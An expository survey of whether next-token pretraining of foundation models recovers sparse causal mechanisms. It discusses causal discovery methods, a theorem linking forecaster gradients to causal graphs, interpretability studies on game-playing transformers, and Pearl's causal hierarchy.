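# Does Next-Token Prediction Recover Sparse Mechanisms? Foundation-Model Pretraining as Structure Learning

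## What a mechanism is and what next-token training asks for

Next-token prediction is the training method behind large language models. A model reads a sequence of tokens (in text, words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This method, also called the autoregressive objective, works on any sequence, such as temperature readings, planetary positions or moves in a board game. A foundation model first goes through this training on broad data, a stage called pretraining, and people then adapt it to many tasks.

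Some process in the world produced the data, often a fairly simple one in which each quantity depends directly on only a few others. Researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts the data well has thereby found that process, partly because they mean different things by "found".

### The loss and its minimum

Write $P$ for the true distribution of sequences and $Q_\theta$ for the distribution that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to them. The model's probability for a whole sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities, and the training loss, the cross-entropy, is

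$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\sum_{t}\log Q_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A model pays heavily for giving a small probability to what then happens. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states the fact about this loss that matters most here:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q_\theta).$$

The first term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the data are. It does not depend on the model, so *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) calls it the irreducible loss. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the loss is lowest exactly when the model gives the true conditional probability of each next token after every prefix that can occur.

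For example, suppose the next word in a weather report is "freezing" 70% of the time and "mild" otherwise. A model that gives "freezing" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of about 0.611 (in natural-log units). At 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at an overconfident 0.9 it is 0.765.

No term in the formula depends on how the model arrives at its probabilities. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied what this means for a close relative of next-token prediction, in which the model fills in a hidden token from the tokens on both sides. They used artificial text whose true probabilities they could compute, so they could tell when a model was near the minimum loss. Models with almost the same loss differed on follow-up tasks, such as classifying the hidden grammatical symbols behind a sentence. Accuracy kept rising with further training after the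 loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones. They also considered a "look-up table", a model that represents a sentence only as the list of correct probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss, but the representations of ordinarily trained models worked better on the follow-up tasks. So the loss doesn't determine a model's internal workings, but training seems to favour some over others. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias, meaning the kind of function a learner tends to choose when the data allow several.

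Two networks can compute differently even when they give the same output for every possible input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull by turning each pixel's coordinates into its colour. An open-ended evolutionary search produced one, and gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, produced the other. Their hidden neurons were radically different. Neither network predicts tokens, so whether language models trained in different ways also differ like this is a separate empirical question.

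### Mechanisms, interventions and environments

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, use the example of weather stations, where altitude affects average temperature. Take mountain villages instead, and add two variables: the heating fuel that households burn and the number of ski lifts. A structural causal model (SCM) of the villages has one equation per variable:

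$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Altitude} &:= U_A\\
\text{Temperature} &:= f_T(\text{Altitude},\, U_T)\\
\text{Fuel} &:= f_F(\text{Temperature},\, U_F)\\
\text{Lifts} &:= f_L(\text{Altitude},\, U_L)
\end{aligned}$$

Each equation gives a variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term $U$, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The sign := shows the direction of causation. Altitude sets temperature, and solving the equation for altitude would not mean that temperature sets altitude. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. This graph has arrows between three of the six pairs of variables, so it is fairly sparse, meaning that few of the possible connections exist.

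A mechanism is one of these rules, assumed to keep working when other parts of the system change. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen turn this assumption into the principle that a system's mechanisms are autonomous modules that do not influence or inform one another. They also hypothesize that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. If the government rations fuel to a fixed amount per household, "Fuel := the ration" replaces the third equation and the other three stay the same, so temperature does not change. Low fuel use in ordinary records is a good sign that a village is warm, but rationing fuel does not make the village warmer. Unlike a merely statistical model, a causal model distinguishes observing a variable from setting it.

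An environment is a setting in which someone gathers data, and some of its mechanisms may differ from those in other environments. In Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's example, the environments are Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes probably differs between the two countries, but the relation of temperature to altitude should be invariant, meaning much the same in both, because the same physics produces it.

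Suppose a next-token model trains on Austrian records that list altitude first and temperature second. It has to learn $p(\text{altitude})$ and $p(\text{temperature} \mid \text{altitude})$, and the latter is the mechanism. If the records list temperature first, the model has to learn $p(\text{temperature})$ and $p(\text{altitude} \mid \text{temperature})$ instead. Both pairs multiply out to the same joint distribution, so the lowest possible loss is the same. But if the two models are then used on Swiss records, the first only has to relearn $p(\text{altitude})$, while the second has to relearn both of its distributions.

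A latent variable affects the data but does not appear in them. If the altitude column is deleted, altitude becomes latent. It is also a confounder, a common cause of two variables, here temperature and the number of ski lifts. Villages with many lifts are cold, so someone unaware of altitude might conclude that lifts cool the air. A predictor without the altitude column should use the lifts, because they carry real information about temperature, and the model with the lowest loss will do so. Its predictions would go wrong only if someone closed the lifts, since closing them would not change the temperature.

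### Structure learning and its classical methods

Structure learning works in the opposite direction, inferring from the records which variables directly depend on which others. When researchers interpret these dependencies as causal, they call it causal discovery.

The oldest methods use conditional-independence tests. Among villages with the same temperature, altitude no longer helps to predict fuel use, which is evidence that no arrow runs directly from altitude to fuel. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes the standard procedure, the PC algorithm. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link whenever it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair independent. It then orients the links it can. The algorithm assumes that the data include all common causes, that no two effects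 cancel exactly, and that the tests give correct results. Even when these assumptions hold, different graphs can imply the same independences. In the village system, the algorithm would find all three links but could not determine the direction of any of them.

Score-based methods rate each candidate graph by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity, and search for the best one. They too usually end with a class of graphs that are indistinguishable given the data.

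*Causal-learn* (2023) explains that a method has to assume something about the form of the equations to determine the direction of every causal link. A common assumption is that noise is additive, so that temperature, for example, equals some function of altitude plus independent noise. If that is true, then in general no equation of the same form fits in the reverse direction, and this asymmetry identifies the cause. This approach fails in the most familiar case, a linear relation with Gaussian noise.

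Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, is a test for causation in time series. *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* describes how it works. We fit a model that predicts fuel use from the past of every series, then leave out the past of temperature and see whether the error goes up. This is very close to what a next-token model does. The test covers only causes that act with a delay, and it can give wrong results when the measurements are too far apart in time. It also depends on having the right variables. *Advances in causal discovery methods for ecological time series* explains that Granger's definition formally compares predictions from all the variables in the universe with predictions from all but one. With fewer variables, the test can identify false causes. For example, if households order fuel when they hear that a cold front is coming,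 and the data don't include the front, then fuel orders "Granger-cause" cold weather.

These methods scale badly, both computationally and statistically. The number of tests in the PC algorithm can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours a variable has, so it is practical only for sparse causal graphs. Score-based methods search a space that grows very quickly with the number of variables. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen count 29,281 possible causal graphs without cycles on five variables and about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ on ten. Long delays make both problems worse, because each variable at each lag is a separate candidate cause. A full Granger-style test of one link among 100 monthly series, with lags of up to two years, has to control for 2,399 other quantities, but thirty years of data contain only 360 observations of each series.

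Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and quantifying causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, measured how extra variables make it harder to detect a link that climate scientists understand well, from Pacific sea temperatures to air temperatures in British Columbia. With one unrelated artificial series in the analysis, the test found the link in 85% of simulated runs. When the Pacific drove the extra series, which then carried some of the same information, the test found the link in 53% of runs. Adding six more irrelevant series lowered the rate to 40%. Their own method first selects the few conditions that matter, and they report that it can handle dozens to hundreds of variables. That is an improvement, but foundation models train on data of a much larger scale.

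### Four meanings of "recovered the mechanism"

Even if a model predicts village records as well as possible, the claim that it has recovered the mechanism can mean four different things.

- (a) Its output depends on the right inputs. Predicted fuel use responds to temperature and, at a fixed temperature, ignores altitude. To test this, researchers vary the inputs, or compute attributions (scores for how much each input contributed to an output), and compare the result with the true graph.
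- (b) Its representation encodes the right hidden variables. If the altitude column is missing, the network's activations, the values it computes along the way, still carry altitude. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple linear predictor that researchers train to read the quantity from the activations.
- (c) Its internal computation has matching parts. Some component does the job of temperature on the way from altitude to fuel. The test is an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formalises: copy the component's activation from a run on a cold village into a run on a warm one, and check that the fuel prediction changes as the causal model implies.
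- (d) It extends to new tasks as the mechanism would. After a few examples of some new quantity that depends on temperature, say frost damage to roads, the model generalises by temperature and not by some accident of the records. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this with an "inductive bias probe": they adapt a model to many small artificial datasets whose outputs depend only on the true state, and check whether it treats inputs in the same state alike and inputs in different states differently.

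Success in one sense does not guarantee success in another. A look-up table of correct probabilities has the right input dependence (a) but no parts that match anything (c). A probe can find altitude in activations that the rest of the network never uses, and Vafa and colleagues point out that when several descriptions of the state are readable, a probe cannot show which one the model relies on. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) therefore requires that the output be computable through the representation, and adds checks that the representation is not a trivial consequence of the data or the task. For matching parts, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes whether a component is necessary, meaning that removing it destroys the behaviour, from whether it is sufficient, meaning that transplanting its activation produces the behaviour. A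 circuit is a small part of a network that is enough for a given behaviour.

### Three views

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, argue that forecasting is already structure learning. They reason that if a small set of sparse, independent mechanisms produces many of the world's regularities, a predictor that scales well is a natural tool for finding them. In support, they prove that, under certain assumptions, a good forecaster's sensitivity to its past inputs identifies the causal graph, which is recovery in sense (a).

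Vafa and colleagues doubt that learning to predict accurately also means learning the mechanism, since Kepler could predict the planets' orbits from geometric patterns without Newton's laws. Their evidence concerns sense (d). When they took a model that predicted simulated orbits well and adapted it to predict forces, it produced a nonsensical law of gravitation.

Others think mechanisms do appear in trained networks, provided the right constraints or data push towards them. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove that networks can recover the latent variables behind their data. The proof requires many training tasks at once and a bias towards functions of low degree (roughly, ones that combine few variables at a time), and the outcome also depends on the network's architecture.

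## The view that forecasting is already structure learning

Wang and colleagues start from the premise that sparse mechanisms produce many of the world's regularities, and the forecaster they propose for finding them is the transformer. This is the network design behind most language models, in which "attention" layers let each position in a sequence draw information from earlier positions. It tends to cope well with many variables, long delays and complicated relations. Wang and colleagues expect three benefits:

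- Amortisation. Forecasting needs no labels, because the next value in the records is the answer. One training procedure could replace the separate search that a classical method runs for each new problem.
- Pretrained priors. A model that has already learned from many systems might need less data to work out a new one. They describe this as a long-term potential.
- Coverage. The same framework handles nonlinear relations, long delays and many kinds of system.

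### The theorem

Their setting is a set of time series, such as daily temperature, snowfall and fuel use in a village. Variable $i$ at time $t$ follows

$$X_{i,t} = f_i(\mathrm{Pa}(i,t),\; U_t,\; N_{i,t}).$$

$\mathrm{Pa}(i,t)$ contains the variable's direct causes among the earlier values of the observed series, $U_t$ stands for hidden processes, and $N_{i,t}$ is independent noise. The causal graph has a link from $j$ to $i$ at lag $\ell$ if $X_{j,t-\ell}$ is one of those direct causes. The theorem makes four assumptions:

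- Conditional exogeneity. Given a variable's direct causes, the hidden processes that affect it are independent of all the other past values. A system with no hidden processes satisfies this automatically.
- No instantaneous effects. Every cause acts at least one time step before its effect. Monthly records would break this assumption if a cold week raised fuel use in the same month.
- Lag coverage. The window of past values that the model receives goes back far enough to include every direct cause.
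- Faithfulness. Every independence in the data comes from the graph, not from an accidental cancellation. Suppose a variable's only effect is to flip the sign of a noise term that is symmetric around zero. It is a cause, but the distribution of its effect is the same either way, so observational data would not show the link.

There are also some technical conditions, mainly that the past values can vary separately, so no series is an exact copy of another.

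Under these assumptions, the link from $j$ to $i$ at lag $\ell$ exists if and only if

$$H^{\ell}_{j,i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}} \log p(X_{i,t}\mid X_{<t})\right)^{2}\right] > 0.$$

Wang and colleagues call this quantity the score gradient energy. It measures how much the distribution of the next value changes when one past value changes slightly and the rest of the past stays fixed. This change is squared and averaged over the data.

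The proof shows that $H$ is zero exactly when a past value is not a direct cause of the target. If a past value is not a direct cause, then by conditional exogeneity it adds no information about the target once we know the direct causes. The conditional distribution therefore does not change with that value, and $H$ is zero. Conversely, if $H$ is zero, the distribution of the target does not depend on that value given the rest of the past, and faithfulness rules this out for a direct cause. Every link runs from past to future, so its direction is known.

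The argument conditions on the whole past at once, so it avoids the PC algorithm's search through possible conditioning sets. This is safe because every input comes before the target, so none of them can be an effect of it. (Conditioning on a common effect of two variables can make them look related when they are not.)

Classical Granger tests usually check whether a past value improves the prediction of the average. The new criterion uses the entire distribution. If wind made tomorrow's temperature more variable without changing its average, $H$ would detect the effect, but a test of averages would miss it. Wang and colleagues cite White and Lu's 2010 result as the closest earlier one. It showed that Granger causality and structural causality nearly coincide under conditional exogeneity. The new theorem adds the assumption of faithfulness, which makes the match exact, and provides a quantity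 computable from a trained forecaster.

When the noise is additive and Gaussian with constant variance $\sigma^2$, the criterion simplifies to $H = G/\sigma^2$, where $G$ is the average squared gradient of the best point forecast. An ordinary forecaster that minimises squared error is then enough, and the experiments use this case.

The theorem holds for any model that fits the conditional distribution well enough, as Wang and colleagues note, so its causal conclusions depend on the assumptions rather than on the transformer architecture. A transformer may make it possible to estimate that distribution well when the past contains thousands of values. The theorem does not require the sparsity in the opening premise, since a dense graph is just as identifiable with unlimited data. Sparsity matters when data are limited, because a learner biased toward few inputs needs fewer examples.

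### A true link and a false one with the same score

Consider two series, where

$$X_2(t) = 0.5\,X_1(t-1) + 0.3\,X_2(t-1) + N_2(t)$$

and the noise has variance 1. The best forecast of $X_2(t)$ is the equation without its noise term. Its gradients are 0.5 and 0.3, so the squared-gradient scores are 0.25 for $X_1(t-1)$ and 0.09 for $X_2(t-1)$. Every other past value scores zero, and the criterion finds exactly the two true links.

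Now remove both links and add a hidden series $U$, which takes a fresh, independent value with variance 1 at each step. It affects $X_1$ after one step and $X_2$ after two:

$$X_1(t) = U(t-1) + N_1(t), \qquad X_2(t) = U(t-2) + N_2(t).$$

This is the cold-front case again, with $U$ as the front, $X_1$ as the fuel orders and $X_2$ as the cold. Yesterday's orders, $X_1(t-1) = U(t-2) + N_1(t-1)$, contain the same $U(t-2)$ that affects today's cold. Their covariance with $X_2(t)$ is 1 and their variance is 2, so their weight in the best predictor is 1/2. The score is 0.25 again. (Dividing by the forecast's error variance, now 1.5, gives $H \approx 0.17$, still above zero.) The criterion falsely indicates a link from orders to cold.

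As with the ski lifts, the forecaster has made no mistake, and more data would only make the weight of 0.5 more precise. Conditional exogeneity fails because the hidden process that affects $X_2(t)$ also affects a past value that is not a direct cause. The false link here depends on the different delays. If $U$ affected both series in the same step, yesterday's orders would contain yesterday's $U$, which is unrelated to today's, and the link would disappear. It would return if the hidden process persisted from day to day.

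### Getting a graph out of the network

In practice, Wang and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation instead of computing $H$ directly. This attribution method starts from a forecast and passes credit for it backwards through the network to the inputs. Their version multiplies each input's value by a gradient, with modified rules at the attention and normalisation layers that reduce noise. They then average the absolute values of the scores over many time windows. In a linear model with standardised Gaussian inputs, this ranks the inputs in the same order as the squared gradients.

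An average score is almost never exactly zero, so they also need a rule for turning scores into links. Their main rule, top-k, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring past values for each target variable. They also tried keeping every past value whose share of the total was above average, but this rule lost accuracy as the window grew. The drawbacks of top-k are that someone must choose $k$ and that it reports $k$ causes even for a variable that has none.

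Wang and colleagues got fairly accurate graphs from attention weights in one-layer transformers but found little in them in deep transformers. Attention weights seem easier to use than gradients because they already form a table of how much each position draws on each other position. After the first layer, though, the position that began as yesterday's temperature also holds information from many other inputs, so a large weight on it in the fourth layer need not mean that yesterday's temperature matters. Other pathways in the network can also amplify or cancel what attention passes on, whereas gradients follow the whole route from input to output.

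### What the simulations found

Wang and colleagues tested the method on artificial systems with known graphs. Most had ten variables, lags of up to five steps and an average of about three direct causes per variable. They trained a new small transformer, with one or four layers, on each dataset of 50,000 to a million time steps. They did not pretrain any model across systems, so the results test coverage but not whether a model can apply what it learned from one system to another.

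The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported links that are real) and recall (the share of real links that the method reports). A perfect score is 1. DYNOTEARS, a score-based method, and VAR-LiNGAM both assume linear equations. PCMCI, which Runge and colleagues developed for large climate datasets, uses independence tests. TCDF uses a convolutional network.

| Simulated system | Transformer | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM | PCMCI | TCDF |
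|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 variables | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Linear, 10 variables, lags up to 50 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Nonlinear, 25 variables | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Nonlinear, noise not additive, 10 variables | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
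| Linear, 10 variables, 10 more hidden | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

On simple linear systems, the transformer is about as good as the best classical methods. Its advantage appears in large nonlinear systems, where its score hardly drops between 25 and 100 variables. It was also indifferent to the type of noise, with an F1 of 0.95 for every noise distribution they tried. (They ran further tests on systems whose graph changes from one period to the next, where accuracy falls as the number of periods grows.)

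I would not take the gap to PCMCI at face value, though. <br>

The 100-variable systems have 50,000 candidate links (100 causes, 100 effects and five lags). In the linear one, PCMCI found every real link but also reported 2,500 false ones, the 5% that a conventional significance threshold lets through by chance. In the nonlinear one, PCMCI found 80% of the real links and the transformer found 60%, but PCMCI also reported about 2,500 false links. The transformer's error counts are consistent with a readout that keeps three links per variable, which is also the simulator's target average. PCMCI would probably have scored much higher if it had kept only its three strongest links per variable. It also used a linear test, and the other two linear methods are linear by design, so the nonlinear rows partly compare a nonlinear method with linear ones.

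The transformer's F1 score falls as variables are hidden, from 0.95 with none to 0.86 with three, 0.80 with five and 0.60 with ten. Wang and colleagues explain that the architecture cannot represent latent variables and so learns spurious links. The hidden-driver example shows why that should happen, but these scores are weak evidence for it. Recall stayed at 1.00 and only precision fell. The error counts imply that the readout reported 30 links in every condition, while the number of real links among the observed variables fell from about 27 to about 13. With ten hidden variables, even a perfect ranking would therefore produce about 17 false links and an F1 of about 0.6. PCMCI gives clearer evidence of harm, because it does not report a fixed number of links and its errors still rose from about 25 to 53.

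Wang and colleagues also propose correcting the transformer's graph by passing it to L-PCMCI, a version of PCMCI that allows for hidden common causes and can remove or reinterpret links. The combination was substantially more accurate than the transformer alone, and starting from a short list of candidates made L-PCMCI's search require much less computation. A similar second step handles instantaneous effects. The forecaster thus supplies candidate links, and a classical method with its own assumptions determines which are causal.

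For more realistic data, they used CausalTime, a benchmark with air-quality, traffic and medical series. Because data were limited, they cut the transformer to one layer and added a penalty that favours sparse gradients. It reached an AUROC, the probability that a real link scores higher than a false one, of 0.87, 0.70 and 0.72 on the three datasets. A plain two-layer network with the same readout reached 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87, so the transformer did better only on traffic. In many of the simulations, a convolutional network did about as well as the deep transformer, as one would expect from a theorem that applies to any good forecaster. They conclude that ordinary transformers need a lot of data and have only a weak inductive bias towards causal structure.

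They come closest to testing a foundation model in an experiment with Chronos-2, a forecaster pretrained on many time series. They applied it without further training to three linear datasets, the easiest kind. Its forecasts were good but not perfect, and the graphs they extracted from it were worse than they had hoped. Fine-tuning improved both, as did adding a label identifying each series, even when the labels were random numbers. They call current models of this kind "noisy zero-shot discoverers" that may not yet be practical, so the case for pretrained priors is still mostly a prediction.

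### Event logs and the claim that better prediction means better graphs

Some related work does reuse one trained model for many graphs. In *TRACE*, Math and Lienhart (2026) study sequences of discrete events, such as the fault codes a car records before it breaks down. They train a next-event model on many sequences, freeze it, and then use it to find which events in a single new sequence influenced which others.

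Suppose a car logs a battery fault at step 3 and a radar error at step 9. TRACE compares the model's probability for the radar error with and without the battery fault in the history. To isolate the direct effect, it replaces the events at steps 4 to 8 with random ones and averages over many such replacements. If the battery fault still changes the probability by more than a small threshold, TRACE adds a link. It estimates conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing one event reduces uncertainty about another, given the earlier history. TRACE changes only the model's input, not the car itself, and it requires the model to give sensible probabilities for sequences unlike those it trained on.

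In simulated sequences with 1,000 event types, TRACE reached an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for a Granger-style test with the same model, 0.67 for gradients multiplied by inputs, and 0.50 for attention weights from a separate model. The low gradient score is notable because Wang and colleagues rely on a similar readout, though they average over a whole dataset and TRACE works on one sequence at a time. With up to 4,000 event types, TRACE's F1 stayed around 0.81. TRACE could also recover the graph well before the model had learned the exact probabilities, and with poorly trained models its errors were mostly missed links rather than false ones.

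Math and Lienhart also applied TRACE to real vehicle logs with about 29,100 event types. This shows the method can run at that scale, but the logs have no true graph to check its output against. Math and Lienhart recommend treating the graphs it produces as hypotheses for experts to validate.

Their theory assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that the model's error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most $\varepsilon$. With $\delta = \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ and $h$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no event, the error in the estimated mutual information is then at most

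$$2\delta \ln 2 + 2(1+\delta)\,h\!\left(\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\right).$$

This goes to zero as the model improves. *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, a later version of the work by Math and Lienhart, describes the result as a duality between prediction and causal discovery, in which lowering the ordinary training loss also lowers an upper bound on the causal error.

However, the bound is very loose. The main comparison used a model with a (normalised) error of 0.05, for which the formula gives a bound of about 1.14, but the mutual information with a yes-or-no event can never exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The guarantee also requires every real link to exceed twice the bound, which is impossible unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.002. So the theorem doesn't yet explain the good empirical results at realistic error levels.

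*SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) extends the method to graphs for whole datasets and to links between events and final outcomes, including 474 types of vehicle failure. It also states the view most boldly: "Every frontier-scale next-token checkpoint is, for free, a causal discovery engine". The proof still assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that every real link is strong enough to detect. In the cold-front example, even a model with no prediction error would produce the false link with complete confidence. Ordinary text has many such hidden common causes, such as the topic of a passage, which influences most of its words.

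### Evidence from training and from inside the network

The results so far concern how a model's output depends on its inputs. Some researchers have instead looked for the causal graph in the network itself. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) gave an early proof that ordinary training can encode that graph in the network.

Nichani and colleagues designed a task in which a fixed graph determines which earlier position each token depends on, while the rule that turns a parent token into its child changes from one sequence to the next. To predict the final token, a model has to work out the current rule from the examples in the sequence, which requires knowing which positions form parent-child pairs. They prove that when each position has at most one parent, gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer solves the task by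 storing the graph in the first attention layer.

This happens because the first layer's gradient contains a measure of the mutual information between each pair of positions. A grandparent can influence a token only through the parent, and information can only be lost on the way, so the parent shares more information with the token than the grandparent does. The parent also shares more information with the token than a sibling does. The largest entries in the gradient therefore correspond to the true links, and training strengthens them. For positions with several parents, they constructed a transformer that spreads the graph over several attention heads (parallel attention units in one layer) and found in experiments that training reaches the same solution.

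This goes further than Theorem 1 in one respect, because it explains how training reaches a network with a matching internal part. But the setting is much narrower. The graph is the same in every sequence, it connects positions rather than quantities in the world, and nothing is hidden. Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026), in *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, report a related effect of training in another simplified transformer. When the causes of a target are strongly correlated, gradient descent filters out misleading cues and settles on a predictor that uses almost only the causes.

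Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, looked at transformers that other researchers had trained on real games of Othello and chess. Their method rests on an analogy. In a linear structural causal model with link weights $G$ and noise $U$, the variables are

$$X = (I-G)^{-1}U,$$

where the matrix $(I-G)^{-1}$ adds up the influence of each variable on each other one along all directed paths. An attention layer also multiplies a matrix of influences between tokens by a set of vectors. Rohekar and colleagues therefore treat the last layer's attention matrix, after rescaling, as $(I-G)^{-1}$ and the vectors as noise. From this they calculate correlations between moves, run conditional-independence tests, and obtain a separate graph for each game and attention head. Unlike TRACE, their procedure allows for hidden common causes. In one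 Othello game, it drew a link from Black's opening move to Black's second move, which was legal only because the opening had flipped a particular disc.

They then tested the models, which had trained on games between players trying to win, on random legal games. For each game they computed a confidence score, which is high when the independence tests clearly separate related moves from unrelated ones. The models were more likely to produce a legal next move when this score was high. In Othello, the difference was statistically significant for games of 15 to 22 moves with the full set of tests, but for only one game length with raw attention values. Removing heads with high scores also did more damage than removing heads with low scores.

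These findings show that the scores track something the models use, but not that the graphs are correct, since Rohekar and colleagues compared the graphs with the rules of the game only in examples. An unfamiliar position could both lower the score and cause an illegal move. The analogy also requires the vectors for different tokens to behave like independent noise, but earlier attention layers have already mixed the tokens. The same mixing made raw attention uninformative for Wang and colleagues. Rohekar and colleagues themselves write that attention captures associations, and that drawing causal links from them takes further assumptions.

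## The view that prediction stops at association, and the reply

The computer scientist Judea Pearl thinks that a network trained to predict whatever data arrive can learn only associations. In his view, more data or computing power will not teach it what causes what. His objection comes from the theory of structural causal models, much of which he developed. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that causal models can perform and that "associational learning systems" cannot.

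### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define each level in terms of an SCM:

- Association, or seeing. What does a symptom tell us about a disease? The answer is an ordinary conditional probability, $P(y \mid x)$.
- Intervention, or doing. If I take an aspirin, will my headache go away? The answer is $P(y \mid do(x))$, where $do(x)$ means that someone sets $X$ to $x$ from outside, as with the fuel ration.
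- Counterfactual, or imagining. I took an aspirin and my headache went away. Would it have gone away anyway? To answer this, we use what actually happened to work out the likely noise terms, replace the equation for $X$, and solve the equations again with the same noise.

One of their examples shows how much the three answers can differ. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms the others. Resistance usually comes with high blood pressure, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, so it mostly reaches the people it helps. In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But only 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug, compared with 40% if nobody were. Among the patients who went untreated and died, the drug would have saved about 2%.

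A model that learned to predict these records would predict 74% and 32%, and an official who mistook those figures for the drug's effect would cause deaths.

### Two coins with the same records

The smallest example of the problem needs only two variables. $X$ is a fair coin, and $Y$ always shows the same face. There are two ways this could come about:

$$\text{Copying:}\quad X := U,\;\; Y := X \qquad\qquad \text{Hidden coin:}\quad X := U,\;\; Y := U$$

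In the copying system, $Y$ looks at $X$. In the hidden-coin system, both look at a coin $U$ that nobody records.

| | Copying | Hidden coin |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 00 half the time, 11 half the time | 00 half the time, 11 half the time |
| $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both showed 0. Would $Y$ have shown 1 if someone had set $X$ to 1? | Yes | No |

A next-token model trained on these pairs reaches the minimum expected loss, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per pair, by assigning probability 0.5 to each face for $X$ and then predicting with certainty that $Y$ matches. Both systems produce pairs with the same distribution, so these predictions are optimal for both, and a larger network or a billion more pairs would not change them.

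Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every SCM there is another with the same observational distribution but different effects of interventions. If the variables depend on each other, a single hidden variable that drives all of them can reproduce the data. If they are independent, there can still be an effect that doesn't show up in the data. In one of their examples, treatment and recovery are unrelated in the records, yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the drug works only on a type of patient who ordinarily never gets it.

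Experimental results usually don't determine counterfactuals either. Suppose half the patients in each arm of a randomised trial recover. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. The trial results are the same in both cases, but a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case and lived in the second. The copying system is an exception, because all the counterfactuals follow once experiments show that $Y$ always matches the value the experimenter gives $X$. In the causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such exceptions have probability zero if one draws SCMs at random from any smooth distribution. Outside these exceptions, answering a question at one level requires knowledge from that level or a higher one.

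That knowledge can be an assumption, though. Bareinboim and colleagues say that the theorem does not make causal inference impossible, and they mention structure learning under faithfulness as a case where such inference works. The theorem of Wang and colleagues also relies on an assumption, about hidden processes, that rules out the hidden-coin system. So the hierarchy theorem is an argument against drawing causal conclusions from observational data alone. For language models, much depends on whether their training text counts as observational data.

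### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) start from Pearl's remark on social media that large pretrained models "are castles in the air." They note that the hierarchy theorem seems to refute the idea that scale alone could produce causal inference, but they see a loophole, because text can state causal facts outright. One could learn that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many towns or by reading it on Wikipedia.

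They formalise this with a "meta SCM", whose variables are facts about another SCM. Their example is that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head (the correlation is 0.79), presumably because rich countries have more of both. In a toy version, a quarter of all countries have many laureates, but half of those that eat a lot of chocolate do. Making a country eat more chocolate would leave its chance of having many laureates at a quarter. Data on chocolate and prizes alone could not establish this, but it is easy to work out from a sentence saying that wealth explains both and that chocolate does not produce laureates. For a next-token model, that sentence is more text to predict, and the link between a causal question and its answer is another association between words.

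They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training text and repeating it lowered the training loss. The model is a parrot in this sense, and it would pick up false causal statements in the same way.

Zečević and colleagues admit they can't really test most of this. A test would require finding where the causal facts in the training text came from and showing that the correct answers also have the lowest loss. Instead, they measured how well models answer causal questions. On 20 questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", OpenAI's GPT-3 got 45% right and Meta's OPT got 20%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. They also asked GPT-3 about pairs of variables from six small causal graphs, and its answers produced noticeably different graphs depending on how the question was worded.

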